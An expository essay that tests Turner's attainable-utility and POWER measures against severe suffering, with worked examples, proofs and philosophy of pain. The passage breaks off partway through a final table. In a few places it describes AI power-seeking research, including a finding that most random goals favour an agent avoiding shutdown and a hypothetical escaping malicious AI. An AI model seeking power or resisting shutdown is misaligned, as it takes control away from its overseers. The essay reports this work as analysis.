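# Whether severe suffering necessarily lowers the sufferer's attainable utility

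## Attainable utility, power and the example of distant torture

*Attainable utility* is a term from research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) for how well an agent can achieve a given goal from its current situation. The researcher Alex Turner proposed that when people call an event a big deal, they mainly mean that it changes their attainable utility, or how well they can get what they want. On that account, an event harms people by reducing that ability.

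It is less clear whether, on this account, severe suffering must lower what the sufferer can attain. Suffering here means a very unpleasant experience that the sufferer minds. A person in agony may still have money, freedom, tools and friends, so a measure that counts abilities might give that person the same score as a neighbour who feels fine. But agony makes nearly everything harder to do, so the score might be lower.

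### Agents, goals and the best available plan

The vocabulary comes from the mathematics of decision-making, and most of it can be illustrated by a father driving to a school play. He is the *agent*, who chooses actions. The *state* is his situation at a given moment, including where the car is, what time it is and how heavy the traffic is. A *utility function* or *reward function* turns a goal into numbers. If his goal is to arrive by six, it might assign 1 to every evening on which he is in his seat by then and 0 to every other evening. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in any state he might reach, such as "stay on the motorway unless it slows down, then make for the station".

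Each policy gives him some chance of arriving on time. His attainable utility for this goal is his chance under the best policy open to him, say 0.95 on a clear road. If a lorry overturns ahead, and the best remaining plan is a train that would get him there on time six times in ten, his attainable utility drops to 0.6. His attainable utility for finishing an audiobook does not drop. Turner (2019) used a traffic jam in much the same way in *Deducing Impact*. The jam is a disaster for late commuters but matters little to everyone else.

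Where a score builds up over time, the best plan has a standard formula. Take a reward function R, a present state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Then

$$V^*_R(s) = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \dots \mid s_0 = s,\ \pi\right]$$

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward, the *optimal value* of a state is the highest expected total discounted reward that any policy π can achieve from that state onward. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), equates attainable utility with optimal value.

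A large change in someone's plans can leave their attainable utility unchanged. In the discussion of *Attainable Utility Theory*, the post in which Turner set out the idea, a reader raised the case of a taxi driver whose passenger names an address. The address determines everything the driver does for the next half hour, but no address is better or worse than another. Turner replied that the driver has learned something, but his ability to get what he wants hasn't changed.

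### A measure of harm that leaves human values out

Turner wanted to stop machines from doing damage that nobody had thought to forbid. A designer can easily reward a robot for making a widget, but penalising every bad side effect is much harder, because each action has many effects and nobody can list all the bad ones. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), by Turner's group, stresses this difficulty. Giving the machine a correct description of human values would solve the problem, but designers who could write that description would hardly need a separate measure of harm. So Turner wanted a measure with no human values in it.

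*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), by Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli, tests an agent that has a set of auxiliary reward functions as well as its task. For each function, the agent compares how well it could do after a proposed action with how well it could do after doing nothing. A penalty for the differences, whether gains or losses, is subtracted from its task reward. In one test, which Turner described on the podcast AXRP (2021), the agent can reach its target by pushing a box irreversibly into a corner or by taking a slightly longer route. The agent isn't told that the box matters, but pushing it into the corner is penalized because it changes how well the agent could achieve many other goals.

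Surprisingly, the auxiliary goals could be random. The agents kept the ability to pursue the correct goal even when it was not one of the auxiliary goals, and in the 2020 follow-up a single random goal was enough. Turner explained informally that abilities tend to go together. For example, a dead agent can do nothing, and a faster one does most things better. Turner and co-authors later used this idea to build a general measure called POWER, a rescaled average of optimal value over many possible goals.

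The 2019 method measures what the robot can still do, even though the loss that matters when it breaks a vase is the owner's. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Turner why. Turner answered that convenience was a big part of it, because a programmer knows the robot's possible actions, while a human's are hard to write down. The robot's abilities can stand in for ours as long as we can still correct the robot and put it to work for us. The choice to measure the robot's abilities matters for the question about suffering because the robot's options may be the same whether or not its owner is in pain.

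More recently, Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measured people's power directly and proposed that AI systems should aim to increase it. They define power as the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. The AI system works with goals a person *might* have, each defined as a set of conditions the world could be in. It does not try to learn people's actual goals, because these change and observers cannot reliably infer them from behaviour. Someone who is certain to attain whichever of eight such goals they choose has three bits of power, because 2³ = 8.

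In a reworked version, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) describe the approach as "completely goal-agnostic" and propose as a working hypothesis that it is enough to make AI systems both safe and useful. They expect it to give a machine reason to protect people from harm. Whether that protection extends to pain depends on whether pain makes any of those possible goals unreachable. If a person in torment could still reach all eight, the score would stay at three bits.

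### Pebbles, Iniron and an asteroid

An example in *Reframing Impact*, a series of illustrated posts, shows the difficulty. Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2019), asked readers to judge how big a deal three events are, and for whom.

XYZ is a robot on the planet Pebblia and one of the Pebblehoarders, who care about collections of pebbles. One day all the pebbles turn into obsidian blocks, which every Pebblehoarder considers worthless. For XYZ, this is about as bad as the end of the world. A human visitor would worry, at most, about relations with the very upset robots.

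The second event is the discovery that people are being tortured on a distant planet called Iniron. We feel drawn to help, but XYZ doesn't, because no pebbles are at stake.

An asteroid strike on Earth is terrible for any human who lives there. It would also be terrible for the robot XYZ if it were visiting, because it would be destroyed and could no longer hoard pebbles.

Turner used the cases to distinguish two kinds of impact. *Value impact* is change that matters only to agents with particular goals, as the loss of the pebbles matters to Pebblehoarders. *Objective impact* is change in ability that matters to agents with almost any goal, as the asteroid does. Most events have some of each. A promotion, for example, brings a post that the employee may care about and money, which is useful for nearly any goal. An agent that ranked all outcomes equally would be an exception, because it would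 lose nothing to an asteroid, but Turner set such agents aside as contrived.

An event has objective impact, in Turner's sense, if it matters "to almost any agent in your shoes". It need not matter to agents in other positions, so a hundred dollars on the pavement has objective impact on the person who finds it and none on anyone else.

The border between the two kinds is not sharp. One reader doubted that a robust distinction exists. Turner took this as a question about events that matter to half of all agents, or a tenth. He declined to draw an exact line but expected natural events to fall near one end or the other. Another reader found admission to a doctoral programme in Berkeley hard to classify, because it helped with that reader's own projects and friendships but was not valuable in itself and was of little use to agents in general. Pain could be similarly hard to classify if it interferes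 with many pursuits but not others.

Asked to clarify the distinction, Turner gave the torture of humans on a faraway planet as the example of value impact. A reader took a similar view in answering the exercise at the end of Turner's *Deducing Impact*, which asked for a one-sentence explanation of why some things seem like big deals. The reader sorted the cases by whether they damage the means that almost every agent needs, and wrote that the torture was "not a big deal from the perspective of any agent", though it ranked low by human values. The reader added that an AI built to avoid shifts in power would readily stop the torture, provided the rescue did not severely incapacitate the torturers. Turner praised the answers in general but did not address the point about torture.

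Both of them are speaking of onlookers. Turner does imagine XYZ on Iniron, still thinking about pebbles, but as a bystander and never as a victim. Yet Turner counts the asteroid's impact as objective because of what it does to agents in its path, even though it would not affect agents on Pebblia either. If we apply the same test to Iniron, we have to ask what torture does to almost any agent in the *victim's* position. "Value impact" is then no longer the obvious answer, because XYZ would not collect many pebbles while being tortured.

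That reply is a little too quick, though, because torture involves more than pain. Torturers also lock people up, injure them and sometimes kill them. Turner told the reader who had asked for clarification that confinement has objective impact, which can be explained without a theory of pain. The hard case is pain on its own. Suppose a victim goes home uninjured, free and with money in the bank, but still hurts as much as before. The Iniron example doesn't settle whether this person has lost the ability to do things or only something that people happen to value.

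The comparison also needs a baseline. Turner points out that impact is comparative. People who had grown up expecting the sun to explode, for example, would find it a big deal to learn that it will not. By that standard, someone in pain since birth, who never expected anything else, may feel no impact, so the standard doesn't help us find out how pain affects attainable utility. The useful comparison is between the sufferer and the same person, in the same circumstances, without the suffering.

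### Whose goals, and how strong a "necessarily"

Even with the baseline fixed, the question of whether severe suffering lowers attainable utility has two meanings. The first is how well the sufferer can still achieve his or her own goals. The second is how well a person in this condition could do, on average, across goals drawn at random from a wide range, most of which the sufferer does not have.

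A person's ability to achieve her own goals can change differently from her average ability across all the goals a person might have. A violinist who loses fine control of one finger may lose almost all her ability to do what she cares about, while her average barely changes. A man who wants only to sit beside his dying wife can lose his savings and driving licence, which greatly lowers his average, and still be just as able to sit with her. An argument about a person's own goals therefore doesn't by itself establish anything about the average, which is what a goal-agnostic measure (one that favours no particular goal, human goals included) is meant to capture.

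"Necessarily" can also mean several things, and they call for different evidence.

The claim that severe suffering lowers the sufferer's attainable utility might be true *by definition*. If suffering is a kind of impaired agency (agency being the ability to form goals, plan and act on them), then no experiment could find a sufferer with unimpaired agency, and the dispute is about whether the definition captures what we mean by "suffering". The claim might instead be true *of any possible mind*, including minds nothing like ours. A coherent description of a creature that suffers terribly and can still do everything it could do before would refute this version, even if no such creature exists. If the claim is only about *human biology*, refuting it would take one real person in severe pain with undiminished abilities. The mildest version is that suffering *usually* lowers what people can attain.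 Exceptions don't refute this version, so assessing it requires knowing how often the loss occurs and how large it is.

The claim that severe suffering lowers the sufferer's attainable utility could hold by definition, for every possible mind, for every human being, or usually. Each version implies the ones after it, so a single real person who suffered severely without losing attainable utility would refute every version except the last.

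### Reward functions as yardsticks

Turner has since added a warning to some of the posts about attainable utility. They treat reward functions as specifying an AI's goals, which Turner now considers a serious misconception. On this later view, reward in reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computations led up to it. A system rewarded for putting away trash may come to care about trash, or about something else that accompanied the reward, and need not care about the reward itself. Its goals therefore cannot be inferred from the reward function used to train it.

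The warning is about how training affects a machine's motives. It doesn't apply to the question about measurement, which uses a reward function only to measure how well someone could do. A coach can ask how fast a runner could cover a hundred metres without assuming that the runner wants to. We can likewise ask how well a person in pain could do at chess, farming or collecting pebbles, and an average over many goals requires only the answers to such questions.

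The question about the sufferer's own goals also assumes that what a person cares about can be expressed as a scoring rule. Turner told AXRP that human goals may not fit this form very well, except in the trivial sense that one can always write a rule that gives full marks to whatever a person did. But a rough rule is often enough. We can say that a carpenter in constant pain can no longer finish the boat she has wanted to build for years without assigning a number to everything else she cares about.

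## When suffering lowers what a person can attain by their own goals

Whether suffering lowers a person's utility depends on what "utility" means. In *Lessons from economics*, the philosopher John Broome complains that economists use the word for two things. One is a person's good, or how well her life is going. The other is a number that represents her preferences, defined so that one outcome has more utility than another if and only if she prefers it. This definition doesn't imply that the outcome she prefers is good for her or pleasant.

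Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, similarly distinguish *experienced utility*, which is pleasure and pain as a person feels them, from *decision utility*, which is the weight an outcome has in her choices. They imagine a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't mind which toaster he uses. The two toasters have equal decision utility for him but very different experienced utility.

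People with normal memories show the same split. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment on 682 colonoscopy patients. For a random half, the doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute after the examination was over. The extra minute was mildly uncomfortable, but for many patients it hurt less than what had come just before, and the group with the longer procedure remembered the procedure more favourably. In related studies, people usually chose to repeat whichever episode they remembered as better. A utility function fitted to such choices can therefore give a higher score to the procedure with more total pain.

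Attainable utility in Turner's sense is about how well an agent can achieve a goal, and a goal can give any weight to the agent's own feelings, including none. If it meant the best experience open to someone, the definition would settle much of the question. A person in endless agony can have few good experiences, if any, so her attainable utility would be low. We would only have to ask how long the agony will last and whether she can stop it. Attainable utility isn't quite decision utility either, because it is scored by the agent's goal rather than by his choices. If the amnesiac's goal includes a painless breakfast, the left-hand toaster sets back that goal every morning, even though he never learns to avoid it.

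### An argument from unmet desire

One account of suffering seems to connect feelings with goals. Michael Brady's *Suffering as Experiential* (2022) holds that a person suffers if and only if she has an unpleasant experience and an *occurrent* desire that this whole experience not be occurring. Brady analyses the unpleasant experience as a sensation together with a desire that the sensation not be occurring. He calls the further desire, about the whole experience, "minding" the experience.

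An occurrent desire is one that is currently active in her mind, such as by moving her to act, drawing her attention or entering into her deliberations. Most desires are inactive most of the time. Someone who would rather not have a slight draught on her neck, but whose wish has no effect on what she thinks or does, has an unpleasant experience but isn't suffering. The definition doesn't require much mental sophistication. Jennifer Corns, who defines suffering as significantly disrupted agency, doubts that a one-year-old could have desires about desires. Brady replies that the desire against the sensation need not be conscious, and that one-year-olds can certainly mind an unpleasant noise.

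Brady doesn't draw any conclusion about attainable utility, but the definition suggests a short argument:

1. Anyone who suffers has an active desire that her experience stop, and that desire is unmet for as long as she suffers.
2. An unmet desire lowers a person's utility.
3. So suffering lowers her attainable utility.

Step 1 follows from the definition and also has some independent support. Derek Parfit held that pains, in the sense that matters morally, are always unwanted while people have them. Heathwood explains in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”* that Parfit pointed to people who take certain drugs and report that their sensations feel the same but no longer bother them. We would call those drugs effective painkillers, which suggests that disliking a sensation is what makes it painful.

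It is less clear what kind of desire this is. A commenter on the forum post *Pleasure and suffering are not conceptual opposites* wasn't sure that Brady's definition makes sense. The desire might be *aversive salience*, the mechanism by which unpleasant or threatening things grab our attention. But then it is hard to see how being averse to an experience would differ from being averse to a bear. If the desire is something else, Brady needs to explain how it works. This matters for step 2 because something can grab a person's attention without corresponding to anything she is trying to achieve.

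The argument is weakest at step 2. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) describes a smoker who resolves to quit. For a month he craves cigarettes almost constantly, but his desire not to smoke is always stronger, and he doesn't smoke. He gets what he most wants all month, yet the month is awful. Heathwood explains this by saying that "wanting" something can mean either being disposed to try to get it or finding it genuinely appealing, and that only the second bears on well-being. On this view, the cravings count towards how well the smoker's month goes, but the resolution to quit doesn't.

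Scoring the same month by the smoker's goal gives the opposite result, because his goal was not to smoke and he achieved it completely. His unmet cravings don't lower the score unless the goal also gives them some weight. Similarly, a strong desire for pain to stop can come and go without being part of what a person has set out to do with her life.

Parfit's case of the addict, which Heathwood also discusses, suggests the same conclusion. The addict wakes each morning with an extremely strong desire for an injection and satisfies it at once from an ample supply. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful. A tally of his satisfied desires would rise every day, yet his life doesn't seem to be getting better. Parfit proposed counting only *global* desires, which are about one's life as a whole or some large part of it. If satisfying a strong desire can leave the total unchanged,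 then presumably failing to satisfy one can too.

The comparison with addiction is imperfect, because hardly anyone regards the wish to be out of agony as a strange compulsion, and most people would endorse it on reflection. But that is a fact about most people's goals. It doesn't follow from Brady's definition, so it can't make step 2 true of every possible sufferer.

### Three people with the same pain

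Step 3 also has a gap, even for people whose goals give weight to the desire. A desire unmet this minute may be met in the next if the person's best available plan gets rid of the pain. An invented numerical example shows how much this matters.

Ann, Bill and Carol each have the same stabbing pain in the jaw. They all mind it, so they all suffer in Brady's sense. Suppose, to leave aside what pain does to people's capacities, that it slows none of them down, and that each can still build a metre of dry-stone wall a day. We look at the next ten days and score each plan by

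$$U = (1-w)\,M + w\,F$$

where M is the number of metres built, F is the number of days free of pain, and w is the weight that the person's goal gives to her own experience. Ann cares only about how she feels, so her w is 1. Bill cares only about the wall, so his is 0. Carol cares about both equally, so hers is ½. Their attainable utility is the highest U they can reach.

| The pain | Ann (experience) | Bill (wall) | Carol (both) |
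|---|---|---|---|
| There is none | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| It ended last night | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| It will stop by itself after two days | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| A free pill stops it at once | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A day at a clinic stops it | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Nothing stops it | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Going to the clinic takes the whole first day, which the patient spends in pain and away from the wall, but nine good days follow. Going therefore gives anyone a score of 9, while staying at home gives 10(1 − w), so anyone whose w is above one tenth does better by going. Ann and Carol go, but Bill stays at home because he would build one metre less if he took a day off.

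When nothing stops the pain, the loss is 10w, so it depends only on how much experience counts in the person's goal. Bill loses nothing in any row, although he suffers as much as the others and may be desperate for the pain to stop. Ann and Carol lose something whenever their best plan still involves pain, and lose nothing if they can end it immediately without giving anything up.

We can compare the numbers within a column but not across columns. As Broome explains, a standard utility function has an arbitrary zero and unit. Carol's scores would represent her preferences just as well if we multiplied them all by seven and added three. The table therefore shows that Ann and Carol each lose something, since no such rescaling can turn a loss into a gain, but not that Ann loses twice as much as Carol.

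The example also assumes that people's goals stay the same. Severe pain might give Bill the same goal as Ann for as long as it lasts, so that he stops caring about the wall and wants only relief. His attainable utility would then be 10 by his settled goal and 0 by the goal he has while in pain.

Philosophers of well-being face a similar choice. In one of Parfit's examples, which Heathwood discusses in the guide, you stay at home with *King Lear* and are glad all evening that you didn't go to a party, but if you had gone, you would have been glad of that too. Parfit concluded that we should judge each evening by the preferences you would have in it. Heathwood gives an example that counts against this view. A billionaire offers you a life you don't want, in a city that doesn't appeal to you, along with a pill that will make you want that life once you are there.

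There is a practical reason to measure attainable utility by Bill's settled goal. A drop from 10 to 0 is meaningful only if both numbers are on the same scale, and his two goals have different scales. But this reason is only practical. Someone who thinks Bill in agony has more authority to say what matters to him will find a large loss where measuring by the settled goal gives none.

### Suffering that is already over

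In the example, pain that ended last night doesn't lower anyone's attainable utility, because attainable utility depends only on what can still happen. Turner and a reader, Martín Soto, disagreed about a far larger case of the same kind.

In *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* (TurnTrout, 2020), Turner argued that human goals are less delicate than those of an agent that values only universes where nobody has ever tied a shoe. Given energy, time and competence, people can build a better future. Much of what they care about seems to add up over time and space, so something bad in one place doesn't stop them from improving things in another. Turner found it unrealistic that learning some particular thing had once happened could partly ruin the whole universe for us forever, as it could if our goals were so delicate.

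Soto replied that it does sound realistic, given how much people disvalue extreme suffering and regret events like the Holocaust. Soto agreed that the future is still worth improving, and that past horrors aren't different in kind from the good we might yet do, so both go into the same sum. But the past's contribution may be so negative that it would be very hard to outweigh.

Their positions are more compatible than they seem. Suppose past suffering contributes −1,000 to the sum, the best plan from now on would add 100, and a lazy plan would add 20. The totals are −900 and −980, which is Soto's point. But past suffering lowers every plan's total by the same amount, so the best plan is still 80 better than the lazy one. Attainable utility excludes the −1,000, so it is 100.

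This argument works only if value adds up over time. Someone whose goal is to get through life without ever being tortured can no longer achieve it after a single day of torture, however well the remaining years go, so past suffering permanently lowers their attainable utility. Turner gives informal reasons for thinking that most human goals are not like this. Soto's appeal to regret doesn't refute them, since people would regret the Holocaust on either view.

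### Suffering that people choose

Suppose that Carol, now free of her jaw pain, discovers a way of hauling stone that hurts all day but triples her output. Her daily score rises from 1 to 1.5, because the two extra metres add a full point at half weight, while the pain removes only the half point for comfort. Her attainable utility over ten days rises from 10 to 15, even though she will suffer every day. Discovering the method could not have lowered her attainable utility, because adding an option never lowers a maximum. The same output without pain would bring her 20, so the pain still lowers her score, but choosing the method doesn't take her below the 10 she could already attain.

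In some activities, suffering may not lower attainable utility at all. In a separate paper on sport, Brady asks why players and spectators willingly take on so much suffering. Part of Brady's answer is that suffering, like caring about an activity, can be a condition of the activity's having value *for* someone. We can recognise that free jazz is valuable without its being of much value to us. If Brady is right, a cyclist might find a mountain stage less worthwhile if it stopped hurting. The cyclist wants the pain to stop, and so suffers by Brady's own definition, but ending the pain would lower the cyclist's attainable utility, which is the opposite of what step 2 implies.

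The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in an interview, Next Big Idea Club's *Why Human Beings Secretly Want to Feel Pain, According to a Psychologist*, that people want more than pleasure, including to be good and to have meaningful lives, and that suffering can be a way of getting these things. On this view, most people are more like Carol than Ann.

### Could anyone fail to be against it?

Bill is harder to believe in. In *Suffering is bad*, Gularte (2023) argues that anyone who forms an attitude towards their own suffering, just for what it is, must be against it. The argument assumes that every experience of suffering has a specific degree of overall emotional aversiveness. Valuing something involves feeling positive about it under at least some conditions, and to value suffering for what it is, a person would have to feel positive about it while undergoing it and attending to how it feels.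 But that positive feeling would make the experience less aversive, so she would no longer be having the suffering she set out to value. Feeling neutral about it would have the same effect. Being against it avoids this problem because suffering already includes an aversion to itself.

Gularte acknowledges a complication, using the example of someone whose haircut is insulted while they enjoy a lollipop, so that their experience is three parts unpleasant to one part pleasant. If they lost the lollipop but gained an equal amount of pleasure from valuing their own suffering, they would value an experience just as aversive overall as the earlier one. Gularte replies that this is a different experience, and that nobody can come to value the original one without changing it. That is enough for Gularte's purposes, but the argument doesn't rule out someone being content to suffer to a given degree.

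If the argument succeeds anyway, Bill's w must be above zero, provided he has any attitude to his suffering, but it could still be tiny. With a w of 0.01, pain that nothing stops would lower his attainable utility from 10 to 9.9. Gularte's claim would therefore guarantee some loss when suffering is inescapable but set no minimum size for it, and it would change nothing where the pain is over or a free pill is available. Even a w of 0.01 depends on counting an aversion Bill feels while attending to his pain among his settled goals, which was the problem with step 2.

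A person's attainable utility depends only on what her goals contain, and she can want not to suffer whether or not suffering is bad in itself. Some philosophers doubt that it is. Delon's *Strangers to ourselves*, for example, draws on Nietzsche to challenge the idea that suffering is bad in itself.

How large w is for real people is a separate question. In *How Much Does Suffering Matter?*, the psychiatrist Brent Kious (2025) argues that distress has limited moral weight because it mainly alerts us to the importance of other things, such as our health or the people we love. But Kious observes that people often give up other interests to avoid distress, for instance by turning down a career that would be too upsetting. Kious also describes two drugs that treat your illness equally well and have the same side effects, except that one also leaves you constantly and mildly anxious. It would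 be hard to understand anyone who was indifferent between them, and anyone who prefers the other drug for that reason alone has a w above zero.

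## What an average over many goals registers

Ann, Bill and Carol have the same pain in the jaw but lose different amounts, because they care about different things. A goal-agnostic measure doesn't reflect those differences, because it averages over a wide range of possible goals.

In *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a formula called POWER. They wanted to know whether machines with many different goals would tend to gather resources and resist being switched off, so they needed a definition of power that didn't depend on any one goal. They don't discuss pain, so the proof and calculations about pain that follow are new applications of their definition.

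### From optimal value to POWER

The formula starts from optimal value, V*, which depends on a single reward function R as well as on the state s and the discount factor γ. To remove the dependence on one goal, imagine a lottery that hands out goals at random, and average the optimal value over everything the lottery might hand out:

$$V^*_{\text{avg}}(s,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)\right]$$

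This is the *average optimal value*. The lottery, 𝒟, is a probability distribution over reward functions. In the simplest version, each state's reward is drawn independently, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. One goal might give 0.93 to sitting in the garden and 0.12 to playing chess, and the next might reverse them.

Turner and colleagues suggest picturing this average through an agent that receives a new task from the lottery every so often and has as much free time as it needs between tasks. The agent should use that time to get to the state with the highest average optimal value, much as an ambulance crew waits near a main road between calls.

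As a measure of power, this average has two drawbacks. It includes the reward of the state the agent is already in, which the agent can no longer do anything about. It also grows without limit as γ approaches 1, because more and more of the future counts at nearly full weight. POWER corrects for both:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\left(V^*_{\text{avg}}(s,\gamma) - \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[R(s)\right]\right)$$

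The subtracted term is the average reward that the lottery gives to the present state. The remaining rewards have the weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes the weights add up to 1. POWER is therefore the average reward per step that the agent can expect from the next step on, with nearer steps counting for more, if it follows the best plan for whichever goal it draws. POWER is calculated from this best plan even if the agent would never find it, so a measure based on what the agent actually does can have a different value.

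If one person is in agony at this moment and another isn't, but the same situations are open to both from the next moment on, they have the same POWER. This would be true even if every goal in the lottery gave enormous weight to avoiding pain, because POWER subtracts the value of the present moment. Pain can affect POWER only by continuing or by changing what the person can do next.

Turner's later warning about reward functions extends to this theory. A 2023 note at the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post that presents the theory, calls the post "practically irrelevant to alignment". (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model made of states, actions and probabilities.) The note also calls the post's narrow technical claims correct, and a definition of ability needs only those claims.

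### Counting lasting outcomes

POWER has a simple value in one kind of case. Suppose an agent can move in one step to any of k states, and that it then stays in the chosen state for good. These k states are its lasting outcomes. Whatever the goal, the best plan is to go to the state with the highest reward, so POWER is the expected value of the highest of k random numbers between 0 and 1. The chance that all k numbers are below x is x multiplied by itself k times. The chance that the highest is above x is therefore 1 − xᵏ, and

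$$\text{POWER} = \int_0^1 \left(1 - x^k\right)dx = 1 - \frac{1}{k+1} = \frac{k}{k+1}$$

An agent with one lasting outcome has a POWER of 1/2, an agent with two has 2/3, and an agent with ten has 10/11, or about 0.909. Each further outcome adds less than the one before, because the best of ten random numbers is already close to 1.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner's dissertation, proves general limits of the same kind for lotteries that give every state an independent reward from the same continuous distribution. POWER is never lower than the average reward, and equals it only when the agent has no choice. POWER is never higher than the expected highest reward among all states, and equals it only when the agent can get to any state in one step and stay there.

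### A painful copy of the same world

We can copy every state in any world of this kind so that, in the copy, the agent is in severe pain and everything else is the same. If walking through a door leads from the hall to the garden, in the copy it leads from the painful hall to the painful garden with the same probability. We write s′ for the painful copy of a state s.

Suppose also that swapping every state's reward with its copy's turns any goal into one that the lottery is equally likely to produce. A lottery that draws each state's reward independently at random from the same range meets this condition. Under these assumptions, s and s′ have the same POWER, for the following reasons.

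1. Pick any goal R, and let R′ be the goal that results from the swap.
2. Every plan that starts from s has a twin that starts from s′ and takes the same actions. The twin passes through the copies of the same states with the same probabilities, so it earns as much under R′ as the original plan earns under R.
3. Since this is true of every plan, it is true of the best one. The optimal value of s under R equals the optimal value of s′ under R′.
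4. R and R′ are equally likely, so the average over all goals is the same for s and s′.
5. The lottery also gives s and s′ the same average reward, so POWER subtracts the same amount from both.

Turner and colleagues prove a more general result for lotteries with independent rewards. On a map of the world with a dot for each state and an arrow for each possible move, two states have equal POWER if relabelling the dots can swap them without changing any arrows. A state and its painful copy can be swapped this way, so they have equal POWER.

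The proof uses no facts about pain, and it would work equally well if the agent had a slight itch in every copied state or was ecstatically happy. It also assumes that the pain changes no transitions, so the agent can still walk to the garden and concentrate on chess. If real pain takes those abilities away, the painful world is no longer a copy, and POWER can fall.

In *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, Turner imagines a psychologically traumatic event that leaves human beings unable to get what they want but doesn't affect trout or AI systems. Turner argues that the event reduces the victims' power, and not only by human standards, because they also become worse at making red cubes, looking reliably at blue things and staying alive. The argument works because the event Turner describes damages people's abilities. It doesn't cover an equally terrible event that leaves them able to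 make as many red cubes as before.

A measure can also miss pain if the programmer who defines the states includes a person's location, money, tools and injuries but not her feelings. Two situations that differ only in how she feels are then the same state, so POWER, like any other quantity that depends only on the state, has the same value in both. Changing the goals in the lottery doesn't help, because a goal can't reward relief from pain if the states don't include pain. Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power has the same problem if the machine's model of the world leaves feelings out. Adding a variable for pain solves this problem, but the painful-copy proof then applies unless the lottery favours one value of the variable over the other.

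### A tormented agent and a dead one

The strangest result comes from comparing torment with death. An agent in constant torment who can still choose among ten lasting activities has a POWER of 10/11, the same as an agent who feels fine and has ten such activities. A dead agent has one lasting outcome, so its POWER is 1/2. Turner and colleagues write that an agent that has been switched off has no power, which in the formula means 1/2 rather than 0, because the dead state also receives some reward under a random goal, and that reward averages 1/2.

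Someone who is alive but can reach only one lasting outcome also has a POWER of 1/2. A paralysed person therefore has the same score as a corpse, whether the person is in bliss or in agony.

Suppose the tormented agent can also choose to die. Death is then an eleventh outcome, POWER rises slightly to 11/12, and dying is best for one in eleven random goals. Turner and colleagues give a similar example, in which one state in a small grid represents being shut down. For ten elevenths of goals, an agent that cares enough about the future does best to avoid that state. Both fractions come from counting states, so death is best for the same fraction of goals whether the other ten outcomes are kinds of torment or pleasant hobbies.

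Turner and colleagues recognise that random rewards are an unrealistic model of goals. They suspect that more plausible goals would also favour gaining power, and they mention rewarding an agent for cleaning a room, making coffee or creating a vaccine for a deadly virus. An agent that has been switched off can't do any of these, so the dead agent's score would fall well below 1/2. The tormented agent can by assumption still make coffee, so its score needn't fall at all. A lottery over useful tasks would therefore favour torment over death by a wider margin, because none of these tasks depends on how the agent feels.

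Andrew Jacob Sauer, a reader, made a related point in a comment on TurnTrout's post. An asteroid strike is a catastrophe for many agents, but it isn't bad by every standard, or even by every standard that people care about. It prevents torture and achieves almost every other goal that consists in something not happening. An AI that aimed to harm people would be much worse, and Sauer thought that calling both a "catastrophe" hid this difference. If such an AI were very likely to escape, and someone had another AI in a box that would turn the world into paperclips, releasing the paperclip AI would be the best option, even though it would make a catastrophe almost certain.

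Turner agreed about the paperclip AI and said that a catastrophe needn't be the worst possible outcome. We can call many outcomes good without thinking that each is as good as possible, and a word for catastrophes is likewise useful even if it covers outcomes that aren't as bad as possible.

That is a reasonable defence of the word, but it doesn't settle how to rank the catastrophes, and POWER often ranks them in the wrong order. If the malicious AI kept its victims alive in torment with ten activities to choose from, their POWER would be 0.909, compared with 0.5 after the asteroid. If it also took away every choice, their POWER would be 0.5 too. With a lottery that treats all states alike, torment can never bring a person's POWER below that of a dead person.

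### What inescapable pain takes away

The painful-copy proof compares two separate worlds, and someone could object that real people move between them. A healthy person could spend the afternoon gardening without pain, or she could hold an ice cube until it hurt and then garden in pain. A person with inescapable pain can only garden in pain. Inescapable pain would therefore remove options, which should lower POWER.

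This objection is correct, and a theorem by Turner and colleagues supports it. If an agent can get from one situation to another, the first has at least as much POWER as the second in the limit as γ approaches 1, where the distant future counts almost as much as the present. The first has strictly more if the move puts some of the agent's possible long-run futures out of reach. A healthy person who falls into inescapable pain loses every painless future, so the onset of such pain lowers POWER in this limit, as long as the states include pain. A goal-agnostic average can therefore sometimes register suffering.

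Pain has to be inescapable to lower POWER much, though. If a person can get from either of two states to the other in one step, Turner and colleagues show that the POWER of the two states differs by at most (1 − γ)/γ. With a discount factor of 0.99 this is about 0.01, so agony that a free pill can stop makes almost no difference. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* shows that if an agent can eventually get from every state to every other, all states have the same POWER in the limit where γ reaches 1. Twenty years of torment that the person could eventually escape would then make no difference to POWER.

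We can calculate how much POWER falls when the pain really is inescapable. Suppose that a person can settle on any of n activities, and do each of them with or without pain. She has 2n lasting outcomes, so her POWER is 2n/(2n + 1). If the pain becomes inescapable but she can still do everything, she has n outcomes left, and her POWER is n/(n + 1). The loss is

$$\frac{2n}{2n+1} - \frac{n}{n+1} = \frac{n}{(2n+1)(n+1)}$$

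| Activities | POWER with a choice | POWER in inescapable pain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
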